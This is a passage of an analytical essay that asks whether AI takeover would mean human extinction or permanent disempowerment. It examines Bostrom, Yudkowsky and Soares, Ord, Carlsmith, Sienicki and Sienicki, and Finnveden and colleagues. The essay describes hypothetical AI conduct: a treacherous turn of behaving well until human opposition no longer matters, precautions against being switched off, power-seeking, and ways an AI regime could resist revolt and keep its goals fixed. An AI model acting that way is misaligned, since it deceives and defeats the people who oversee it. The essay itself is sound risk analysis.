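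Bostrom notes exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or because others care what its goals are. It might drop part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Or it might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become motivated by compassion. A singleton needs nobody's trust, so the exceptions that depend on other agents would mostly stop applying once it had taken control. A goal about its own goals could still matter to survivors, because a system that wanted to become more compassionate might one day give them back their influence. But somebody would have had to build that goal into the system, or it would have had to arise by chance.

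All of this concerns whether an agent would want to keep its goals, but an agent can want to keep them and fail. Bostrom addresses the ability to keep them in one case. He imagines the AI sending out self-copying space probes and protecting their software with encryption, repeated proofreading and error-correcting code, so that a random copying error is arbitrarily unlikely to pass to the next generation. A system might also change because it learns something or reinterprets a goal that was vague to begin with, and error-correcting code doesn't protect against that.

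For the goals to outlast nearly everything of value, the protection would have to be far more reliable than anybody has achieved with any institution or machine, though not perfect. Bostrom allows at least trillions of years before the universe becomes inhospitable to information processing. One trillion years is ten billion centuries, and over that time a steady chance of one in a trillion per century that the goals change adds up to about 1%.

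### Which steps lead to extinction?

Bostrom combines these steps at the start of his chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. The first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, its goals could easily have nothing to do with ours, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. Human bodies are made of atoms it could use, people depend on many more resources around them, and they might also be a threat to it. So the outcome could easily be that "humanity quickly becomes extinct". Bostrom adds that the argument leaves some questions open, in particular whether a project could prevent its AI from gaining a decisive advantage or give the AI acceptable goals.

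He describes two ways the deaths might happen. The AI might strike first, with weapons it had developed and distributed in secret. Or, if it was sure people could not interfere, it might not target them at all, and they would die when it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing plants.

Some of these steps mainly explain why people would die, while others explain why any survivors would not regain control.

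| Step | For extinction | For permanence, if people survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The AI can carry out its plans against resistance | A revolt fails, at least at first |
| One unified agent in charge, which does not age | Adds little | No rival, coup or succession |
| Goals unrelated to human values | The AI has no reason to spare anyone | The AI has no reason to hand back power |
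| Preservation of goals | Adds little if people die quickly | No later change of heart |
| Use of all available resources | People lose what they live on | The AI keeps growing stronger |
| Foresight of resistance | People find out too late | The AI prepares for each revolt |

The last row comes from what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI with hostile goals would behave well while people could still stop it, and would reveal those goals only once human opposition no longer mattered. A post on the Oxford University Press blog applies the same reasoning to the off-switch. A superintelligent agent at large would presumably expect people to try to switch it off, and would take precautions if it minded. The post asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a small off-switch on the back of the neck.

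In Bostrom's argument, the AI preserves its goals for trillions of years, which would be unnecessary if it only had to kill everybody within a few weeks. He includes this because he is also concerned with what happens to the stars. He estimates that the resources within reach could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives, and he wants to show that the AI's goals would determine how those resources were used. He needs to show this even for the case where everyone dies. The AI would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life, so killing every human would count as an existential catastrophe only if the AI then wasted the future and kept wasting it.

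Bostrom's 2014 book already contained material for an argument that disempowerment would be permanent, and the most useful part may be its account of how an AI would accumulate resources. Bostrom argues that a patient and careful singleton above a fairly low threshold of ability would almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reached an extremely high level. People confined to one planet, or to whatever the AI allowed them, could not keep pace. The gap would widen, which is a reason to expect the recovery rate to start low and then fall. But this doesn't show how fast the rate would fall, and Bostrom applies the point to the AI's hold on the universe, not to a population living under it.

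### Why would anyone be left alive?

The steps in the right-hand column of the table don't automatically apply to survivors. If people are alive after a superintelligence takes over, some part of the argument for extinction was wrong, and that error may also undermine the argument for permanence.

The AI may have been unable to kill everyone, or may have thought the attempt too dangerous. In that case, its advantage was smaller than Bostrom assumes, and the survivors may still be able to hurt it. Or it may need people to run the power stations, which gives them some leverage until it can replace them.

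The case for permanence is strongest where the AI has an overwhelming advantage and its goals happen to involve people. In an example from the book, reprinted on a university page, an AI has the goal of pleasing its project's sponsor, and the best way to achieve it is to turn him into a grinning idiot, which he didn't want. If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, "any attempt to stop it will fail". The sponsor survives, but the AI would resist any effort to restore him because that would conflict with its goal.

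But the example of an AI that calculates digits of pi no longer supports the argument once the AI's goals involve people. A goal about people might include their running their own affairs, or might be vague enough for the AI to revise its interpretation. Whether such an AI would keep people powerless for ever depends on details of the goal that the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

### How readers merged the two outcomes

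In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which survive but whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. He argues that humans would remain in that position because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences. "Our fate would be sealed," he writes. This claim of permanence applies whether people live or die, and Bostrom makes it before saying which he expects.

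Many readers took the argument to be only about human extinction. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, uses an argument-mapping notation to set out the book's central argument. In his version, the main thesis is that a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion is existential catastrophe, "i.e. the extinction of human civilization". In the supporting argument, the AI takes control of all resources on Earth and reduces humans to mere means, which leads to the extinction of human civilization "as we know it". These two descriptions are not equivalent, because civilization as we know it could end while billions of people were still alive, and people who serve as means have to be alive, at least for a time.

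Betz also discusses instrumental convergence without mentioning the preservation of goals, though he does mention the acquisition of physical resources. His version of the argument gives an AI the power and motive to take over, but doesn't explain why it would still want the same things a thousand years later. This omission hardly matters if civilization ends because everyone dies, but if it ends only "as we know it", the case for permanence depends most on the premise he left out.

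Journalists made the same simplification. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, summed up the book's warning as the risk of humanity "engineering its own extinction". This is a fair short summary of the chapter on doom, but it leaves out the second half of the definition of existential catastrophe.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further by using the name of one outcome for both. Its "extinction doctrine" is the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The paper does explain why disempowerment would be permanent, arguing that the systems would be so powerful that regaining control would be impossible. This is the decisive strategic advantage again, which rules out retaking control by force but leaves open whether the systems' goals would stay the same.

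### Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction as a conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and influenced much of Bostrom's book, also writes as though losing control and dying were the same event. But he is predicting that people would die if they lost control, and he gives reasons for that prediction.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes how an AI without hands might get control of matter. Bostrom retells the scenario. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with such technology would not need to threaten or govern people. It could rearrange all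 the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, which would kill people unless those goals gave weight to what happened to them. The AI would not have to hate anyone to do this, since it could use the atoms in human bodies for something else.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, addresses an earlier step in the argument. He asks how much more ability a system would gain by using its existing ability to improve itself, and whether the returns would be high enough to sustain rapid growth. The answer affects how likely a system is to gain a decisive advantage, but it doesn't settle whether the system would then kill people or rule them.

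Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the fullest case for extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems end up with preferences only loosely related to what the developers intended. A superintelligence could satisfy such preferences better by taking the matter and energy people use than by keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could find something better than humans for every purpose they consider, including labour, trade and company. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because those who had built one superintelligence might build another. Even if it ignored them, its industry could eventually make the planet too hot to live on.

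A critic could reject any of these steps. The weakest is probably the claim that the AI would have no use for living people. To spare them, it would have to give up very little compared with what it could get from the rest of the solar system, so a slight preference for keeping them alive might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI could slightly prefer something like people without preferring people as they are. The two sides disagree about what training produces, and no superintelligence exists for them to examine.

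The disagreement is about whether anyone would survive. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody would, they don't have to explain why survivors would never regain control. Their book doesn't separately prove that any survivors would be powerless for ever, though what it says about the AI's superior ability would help support that conclusion.

### Is "conflation" a fair charge?

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and he says little about disempowerment because he does not expect it. He does not treat evidence for one outcome as evidence for the other.

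Bostrom's 2002 paper has a different fault. It includes rule by a flawed superintelligence among disasters that are permanent by definition, but gives no reason why such rule would be permanent. Bostrom can hardly have confused this outcome with extinction, because he put the two in separate classes.

Over several chapters of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent ruler would have no rivals, face no coups, not age, want to keep its goals and foresee resistance. These points all bear on whether it could lose power, so he does not merely assume permanence. However, he does not combine them into an argument about people left alive under its rule. In the chapter on doom, he sets out to argue for existential catastrophe, and his opening argument ends in a quick extinction. A reader could easily conclude that the case for extinction also covered permanent disempowerment.

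The charge applies best to later writers who cite *Superintelligence* for the conclusion that humans would permanently lose control, but drop its premises. The book's argument depends on a single, unified and vastly superior AI with fixed goals. There is no such AI in Christiano's world of competing factions, or in a world where people gradually hand over their institutions to many ordinary systems.

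## Have later writers argued that disempowerment would be permanent, or assumed it?

Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI ruler to last depend on there being a single superintelligence with fixed goals and no rivals. Some influential accounts written since 2020 drop that assumption but still claim that humans would lose power for good. A few give new reasons for the claim, while others make it part of a definition or avoid it by discussing only extinction.

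### Ord's unrecoverable dystopias

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues in a form with little value, and nobody ever manages to change it. Humans permanently living under AI systems that wasted the future would be in such a dystopia.

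The word "unrecoverable" limits the category to permanent outcomes, as "irremediably" does in Bostrom's definition of flawed realization, but gives no reason to expect permanence.

Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but the structure of society stops people from changing it together. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In the third, most people want the world they have but are mistaken about how good it is. AI rule would usually resemble the second kind, with AI systems in place of the small group. An imposed dystopia ends if its rulers weaken or change their minds, while one that people want may last because nobody tries to end it. An argument that AI rulers could put down every revolt therefore applies to only some of these dystopias.

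Ord says that an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. He also says that an AI system could copy itself onto an unknown number of computers and be very hard to eradicate. This explains why the first attempts to shut it down might fail. But over thousands of years the copies would need electricity and new hardware, so they would survive only if the AI also controlled the power stations and factories, or if people kept supplying both.

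Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out a difficulty in Ord's idea of potential. Ord leaves open how the futures available to humanity determine the value of its potential. One option Ord mentions is to use the value of the best future still open to us. But if AI systems ruled the world, a very good future would still be "open" in the sense that they could bring it about if they chose to. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he won't do. On this reading, hardly any catastrophe with survivors would destroy humanity's potential. The alternative is to account for how probable the good futures are, which requires estimating the chance that humans recover.

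### Carlsmith's fifth premise

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes an argument with six premises, each about what will happen by 2070 if the earlier ones are true. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. The second is that people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some of the deployed systems seek power and do a great deal of damage (say, more than a trillion dollars' worth). The fifth is that this power-seeking grows to the point of "permanently disempowering ∼all of humanity", and the sixth is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

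In April 2021, Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a probability of 40% and the sixth 95%. His probabilities for the first four multiply to about 14%, and all six multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised that overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes these numbers as rough, unstable and subjective.

Carlsmith's 40% covers both AI systems disempowering nearly everyone and people never recovering. He doesn't estimate the chance of recovery separately. If he assumed the loss would be permanent, 40% is his probability of disempowerment. If he thought people would recover half the time, he must have thought disempowerment 80% likely. The total is 5% either way, but a reader who takes the 40% as the chance of losing power alone, and who thinks people have an even chance of getting it back, would halve the total to about 2.5%.

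The word "permanently" is missing from the abstract, where the problem scales to "the full disempowerment of humanity" and that disempowerment is a catastrophe. With this wording, the sixth premise would have to include the claim that humans never recover, and 95% would be a much bolder estimate for it.

In his own discussion of the sixth premise, Carlsmith asks whether a future run by AI systems would be bad, rather than whether it would be permanent. It might not be bad if all sufficiently intelligent systems end up with similar, good objectives, or if the systems that took over were conscious and happy, or partly shared our values. He doubts that systems would converge on good objectives because those objectives were right, and he leaves most of the other possibilities unexplored. He also restricts the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment, since he thinks sharing power with AI might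 be the right choice if people made it knowingly. These questions make sense once the fifth premise has established that the loss is permanent. His reasons for thinking the loss is permanent are scattered through the report, and he offers them mainly as reasons to fear losing control.

One difference from nuclear contamination is that AI systems that wanted power would work against anyone who tried to remove them. They might also be better at it than the people trying. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it decays by itself, whereas an adversary can repair its defences and learn from each failed revolt, so the recovery rate might fall over time. On the other hand, an adversary can change its aims or fight with its allies.

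Another reason comes from Carlsmith's doubt that sharing power with a misaligned system would be stable in the long run. People might leave such a system some of its power if they couldn't remove it, perhaps because it had too many back-up copies or controlled weapons that would make a war ruinous. A system with long-term goals would still have a reason to want more power, and it would get opportunities to take it as long as it was around.

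This applies to AI systems the same reasoning that makes recovery certain when its rate is constant. If AI systems have a small chance every century of taking the power that humans have left, and that chance doesn't fade, Carlsmith has a good reason to expect a shared world to end in complete disempowerment. But that isn't a reason to think that people could never reverse the result. If repeated opportunities favour whichever side is out of power, they would favour humans afterwards. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to show that AI systems would guard their position much better than humans had guarded theirs. Carlsmith's point about intelligent adversaries gives some support for that.

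Carlsmith also does without some of what made Bostrom's ruler look durable, since his argument doesn't need a rapid takeoff or one system that dominates the world. Many misaligned systems could compete and cooperate with one another while humans lost their influence over all of them. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. He thinks our position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems were misaligned and those systems drove most scientific and economic growth.

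The comparison shows that a divided group of rulers can exclude a weaker species, but it is weaker evidence about how long the exclusion would last. Chimpanzees have never tried to regain control and have no idea that they lost it, while human survivors would have libraries and would know that people built the first of these machines. Divided rulers can also fall out with each other. Carlsmith himself warns that "better than human" is very different from "arbitrarily capable", and that getting and keeping power on a large scale is harder than seeking it.

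In his chapter on correction, he says that after a serious failure people might recall products, change the law or ban whole classes of systems. He mentions the retreat from nuclear power after accidents and the general refusal to clone human beings, and he thinks such responses could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But they all depend on courts, companies and governments that people still control. Disempowerment would take that control away, so his grounds for optimism before a takeover mostly don't apply after one.

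*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's fifth premise in a shorter form. An appendix matches his premises to the review's own claims, and the fifth becomes the claim that misaligned power-seeking "will lead to permanent human disempowerment". Evidence that today's systems have the wrong goals or seek power would support earlier steps in the argument, but it wouldn't show how long people would stay powerless.

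*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in what writers mean by "power". It cites Bales's view that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. It also examines a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI system could seek this kind of power out of a selfless wish to help people. The theorem uses none of Bales's three notions of disempowerment. Anyone who wants to use it in Carlsmith's argument therefore has to connect it to a loss of human control, and then explain why the loss would last.

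### Putting permanence into the word "capable"

Another version of the argument is deductive and sets its deadline at 2100. It defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. Extinction is one such condition, because it leaves no one to determine that future. In the other, humans live as chimpanzees do now, ruled by beings who form their goals without regard to what their subjects want.

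The argument starts from the claim that humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. If we can build such AI, somebody will, because the incentives are strong and many groups will eventually have the means. Some of it will be misaligned, and some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity permanently, because doing so helps with a large range of goals. If an AI capable of this tries, it will succeed. This last step is almost true by definition, since "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried.

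The argument is valid, but its conclusion about permanence depends entirely on the first premise, which requires both that an AI could defeat humanity and that the defeat would never be undone. Writers usually support this premise by listing AI's advantages. Signals travel faster in computers than in neurons, AI systems don't get tired, they can share information almost instantly, and an organisation that could afford to train a powerful one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. They might also speed up AI research, and people might hand them control of important infrastructure. These are reasons to expect the AI to win, and some of them, such as not tiring and being able to make copies of itself, would also help it keep control afterwards. But we can't infer from them whether the systems would still want the same things, or still be united, after ten thousand years.

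The case for extinction is separate and more direct, and it resembles Bostrom's: a misaligned AI would take the resources people need and have no reason to keep them alive. If this is right, most of the probability of "permanent disempowerment" comes from extinction, which is permanent without further argument. But the broader term makes the conclusion look more robust than it is. Someone who thinks the AI would spare people can't fall back on permanent disempowerment as a safer claim, because the premise about capability gives no separate reason to think survivors would never recover.

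Critics have also objected that this notion of disempowerment is too vague. It might cover both a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but are rich and well treated, and one in which AI systems keep them poor and oppressed forever. Defenders reply that they mainly mean oppression or extinction. Humans' prospects of regaining influence would also differ between the two worlds. Rich people with property and schools would have far more resources for regaining it, though they might also want it less.

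### Restricting the topic to extinction

A writer can avoid the question of permanence by considering only extinction. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, observe that most scholars count human extinction as an existential outcome, but few think it is the only one. They found only one author who limits the definition to extinction, although two other works describe that definition as the most common. They focus on extinction themselves because it is the least controversial category.

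This is a reasonable choice, but it means they have to show why people would die. In their version of the classic argument, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would probably adopt subgoals "inimical to human interests", and so AI could pose an existential threat. But poverty and imprisonment are also inimical to human interests, so the last step needs a reason why the subgoals would kill everyone, if the outcome is extinction, or why people would never recover, if it is disempowerment. Their premises include neither reason, though a defender could add one.

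They also use "decisive strategic advantage" in a weaker sense than Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*. They mean ability well above the human level in some relevant domains, while Bostrom meant enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. An AI could have the weaker kind of advantage and still lose a war, so having it is less reason to expect lasting control.

Recovery can still matter even when the topic is restricted in this way. Vold and Harris distinguish catastrophes that kill everyone directly from those that remove our ability to flourish, so that humanity dies out over a longer period. They consider direct extinction by AI even less likely than the indirect kind. Disempowerment could be the first stage of an indirect extinction, for instance if AI systems gradually took over the land and water that people depend on. The survivors would then die out only if they failed to regain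 control in time, so an argument about indirect extinction has to include an estimate of their chances of recovery.

In *Extinction of the human species*, a University of Cambridge review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explicitly limits his discussion to existential risks that relate to extinction, though he explains that existential risk also includes collapse without recovery and some dystopias. He may therefore use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, but he doesn't treat extinction and disempowerment as the same thing. He asks what could kill everyone and how likely it is. For AI, the main scenario he describes is a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and, indifferent to our survival, changes the Earth's environment so much that people die out.

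A problem arises when he cites estimates from writers who used the wider meaning. He reports Ord's estimate of about one in six for an existential catastrophe in the coming century, and says that most of it comes from a one in ten chance of *extinction* from unaligned AI. In Ord's book the one in ten is also a probability of existential catastrophe, so it includes unrecoverable dystopias in which people survive. If half of that probability were for worlds with survivors, Ord's estimate for extinction by AI would be one in twenty, but we can't infer the actual split from the total.

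### What the survey question takes for granted

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked about extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Taken literally, "similarly permanent" limits the question to disempowerment that never ends. Respondents therefore have to estimate how likely people are to lose power and how likely they are never to regain it, then add the combined probability to that of extinction.

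The wording presupposes that a loss of power can be permanent, as death is. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and another 10% chance of AI rule that lasts many thousands of years, after which humans would certainly recover. With the same beliefs about AI, she should answer 5% if she takes "permanent" strictly and 15% if she takes it to mean "for longer than anyone can plan for". A respondent who thinks permanent disempowerment is impossible can only report a number for extinction, and nobody reading the results can tell that this is what the number means.

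ÓhÉigeartaigh paraphrases the question as one about extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", which changes what respondents would have to judge. Fifty thousand years of misery might be as bad as extinction or worse by some people's standards, but it would not be similarly permanent.

### Dependence and speed

Some recent writers give reasons that don't require the AI systems to be hostile. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), each gain in efficiency makes people more dependent on AI. A company that kept human managers would lose to its competitors, and a country that took AI out of its armed forces would be outmatched. Pressing the off switch becomes ever more expensive because it would cut off people's livelihoods. In the end, AI systems effectively control the economy without having seized it. (Kulveit and colleagues go further in their account of a gradual loss of influence,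 which they call "global and permanent".)

Dependence is a good reason to think that control would be hard to win back, and harder the longer people waited. But if the systems stopped providing for people, or broke down in a war or a natural disaster, people would have much less to lose by doing without them. To show that the loss of control would be permanent, someone would have to rule out such failures or explain why people couldn't use them to take back control.

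Speed is another reason to expect permanence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's view that an AI able to improve itself might gain ability very quickly by human standards. Strategies that rely on people reacting to AI systems, restraining them or punishing them would then probably fail in the long run, and the first such system's goals could mostly determine the "final outcomes" for intelligent life from Earth. "Final" here means permanent. But speed explains only why people would react too late. After a takeover, the survivors and their descendants could look for a weakness for as long as they liked. Their chances would depend on how far ahead the AI had got and whether it stayed ahead.

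Karnofsky's definition of AI "defeating" humanity, which the same paper quotes, excludes weaker outcomes such as subtle manipulation, but it doesn't require that people stay enslaved or contained permanently. Carlsmith's fifth premise and the deductive argument do include permanence.

### Permanence as a separate thing to prove

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two claims most carefully. They define three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. In a collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Under disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they permanently lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. These outcomes can overlap, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another.

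The part about realistic means narrows the third endpoint. People who live comfortably under AI systems and could take back control by a vote, but never hold one, might go without influence for ever. They would still have a realistic way to regain it, so this wouldn't count as permanent disempowerment. But a formal right to take back control isn't enough, because it might be useless if nobody still knew how to run the power grid without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that independent fallback systems, human expertise and tested procedures for switching over could keep such a right usable. People could still disagree about what counts as realistic, since a route that looks hopeless to one generation may look realistic to a later one.

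Their notation starts with some hazardous process F, which could be a sudden disaster or a slow institutional change. E_agency is the event that people permanently lose meaningful influence. The chance of avoiding this, given F, is

Q_agency = P(not E_agency | F),

so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency. There are matching quantities for extinction and collapse. A further quantity, H_agency, stands for how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal.

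Two of the recovery rates used earlier show how Q_agency differs from the chance of recovering by a given date. Suppose that AI systems have disempowered humanity but humanity survives. If the recovery rate is a constant 1% per century, Q_agency is 1. If the rate starts at 10% and halves each century, Q_agency is only about 0.19. But after the first thousand years, about 10% of the worlds with the constant rate have recovered, compared with about 19% of those with the falling rate. Ranking the two by recoveries up to that point would put them in the wrong order. Sienicki and Sienicki want anyone who has estimated the chance of recovery by a certain date to report it as such.

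They also warn against combining the probabilities carelessly. Extinction also ends human influence permanently, so E_agency includes it. If someone puts extinction at 5% and permanent loss of influence at 8%, the chance of either is 8%, not 13%, and the chance that people survive but stay powerless is 3%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint is no better, because the same events may cause several of them.

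To get the total risk, they divide the possibilities by whether AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, which they call C. If E is the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C),

where Q_cat is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after such a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and Q_cat is 0.8. The first term is then 2%. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe has a probability of 3%, the total is 5%, and someone who looked only at disasters would miss more than half of it. (These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't give any of their own.)

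The formula also shows why the chance of recovery can be misleading by itself. Suppose ten of 100 possible worlds suffer a catastrophe and eight of the ten recover. A new safeguard prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Two of the three remaining worlds recover, so the chance of recovery, Q_cat, falls from 80% to about 67%, even though the number of worlds that end in permanent loss falls from two to one.

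None of this makes permanent disempowerment more or less likely. The formula follows from the rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that it can't replace an account of causes. For a gradual loss of influence, they describe a chain in which people transfer authority to AI systems, their ability to shape decisions weakens, and the means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Today's evidence is mostly about the first step, since people can observe how much they delegate. For the last step, someone would have to explain why the means of restoration would never come back, for instance why later generations couldn't relearn lost skills.

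## How could control over humanity be kept up indefinitely?

No regime in history has lasted for ever, so anyone who expects AI systems to rule indefinitely has to explain what would be different. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed explanation. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The goal could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, revering one religion, or always doing what some group of people would have wanted.

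Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They mostly consider people who want an institution to last and know how to build AI that shares its goals. An AI takeover differs because it would usually happen when people have failed to build AI like that.

### Why past regimes ended

A regime that covered the whole world would have no outsiders to threaten it. Outsiders have ended some past regimes. Germany lost the Second World War 12 years into Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", and Spanish invaders and their native allies brought down the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet visited in 1853.

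Rulers also die, and their successors may want to rule differently. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended either in military defeat or because new leaders made them less totalitarian. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan calls succession the key to how long such regimes last. He argues that rulers would like to shield their future successors from demoralizing foreign influences, but that a state that did so would fall behind its rivals, a problem a world government would not have.

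Ageing may matter less for other dictatorships. Finnveden and colleagues mention a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators presumably lose power for other reasons first. AI rulers wouldn't age, and if they kept copies of themselves in many places, accidents and assassins couldn't destroy them either.

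New technology has changed what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop once civilization had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier if one coalition got so far ahead that no invention could help a powerless group overtake it.

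Finally, people sometimes overthrow their rulers. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which would not happen if loyal AI systems did those jobs. Others succeed by overcoming the regime's supporters, but people would be far too weak to do that against a sufficiently powerful AI regime.

Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete. They use it to show that the short duration of past regimes is weak evidence about how long future ones could last. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. But a regime could easily last that long without being permanent.

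### Preserving a goal for a billion years

The founders of an institution can't foresee every case that will arise. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology they had never heard of. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing minds as well as texts. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, an institution could store emulations of its founders. Otherwise, it could store an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. Whenever the goal was unclear, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask.

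A stored mind is a string of digits, so error correction can protect it. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and regularly reset them all to the majority value.

Suppose the file is a petabyte, or 8 × 10^15 bits, and each bit has a probability p of about 1.5 × 10^−11 of flipping on any day, a plausible figure for ordinary computer memory. The institution keeps five copies of each bit and resets them once a day. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

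10p³ ≈ 3 × 10^−32

per bit per day. There are about 3.65 × 10^11 days in a billion years, so the chance of even one lasting error in the whole file over that time is about 1 in 10,000. With three copies of each bit there would be about two million errors.

This doesn't help if a fire destroys the whole data centre, so the institution would also keep the file in several places. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and the institution could replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 0.04%. The two precautions multiply the storage by 25, which is practical for a few important minds but not for every file a civilization produces. Similar methods protect a running computation. The extra hardware they need grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles it.

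The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. A world war or a faulty update sent to every site could damage all the copies at once, so the institution would need to guard against those separately.

### Carrying out the goal faithfully

A perfect record of a goal is useful only if the systems in charge keep following it. Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons AI might eventually be more reliable than human officials. It need not have competing desires for status or sex. Developers could test it in many simulated situations, including some that tempt it to misbehave, and might learn to read its thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably follow the goals it is given, but suspect that researchers would solve it with enough time and effort.

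An AI that starts out with the right goal might still drift from it as it learns. If the goal is a separate component, the AI can learn new facts without altering it. But humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems do the same, an unusual experience might shift their values.

An institution could limit drift in its AI systems by resetting them often. For an important decision, it could start up the original version, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start up several copies, brief each one differently and compare their conclusions. Less experienced copies could supervise systems that needed a long memory for their work. If drift was random, a majority vote among many systems would remove most of its effect.

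Resets help make control permanent because they stop small changes from accumulating. A system that changes slightly every century will eventually end up far from its original goal, unless resets keep returning it to its starting point, in which case the whole change would have to happen between two resets.

If some topic kept producing disagreements, the institution could avoid that topic. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry, or all technological progress, so that its systems never faced a question their makers had not considered. This would be terrible for the civilization, but an institution that cared only about keeping its goal might do it anyway.

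In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could keep control indefinitely. It would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and design every military and police robot to obey it. From time to time, it would reload the original AGI to check the later ones. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

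Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about faithful execution than about the other parts of their argument. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Preventing disruption

For the last part of the argument, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. It would resemble Bostrom's singleton, and could arise if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it.

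Natural disasters would be a small threat to an AI civilization. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger human civilization mainly because the dust they throw up can block the sun for years. AIs could get through that on nuclear power or stored energy.

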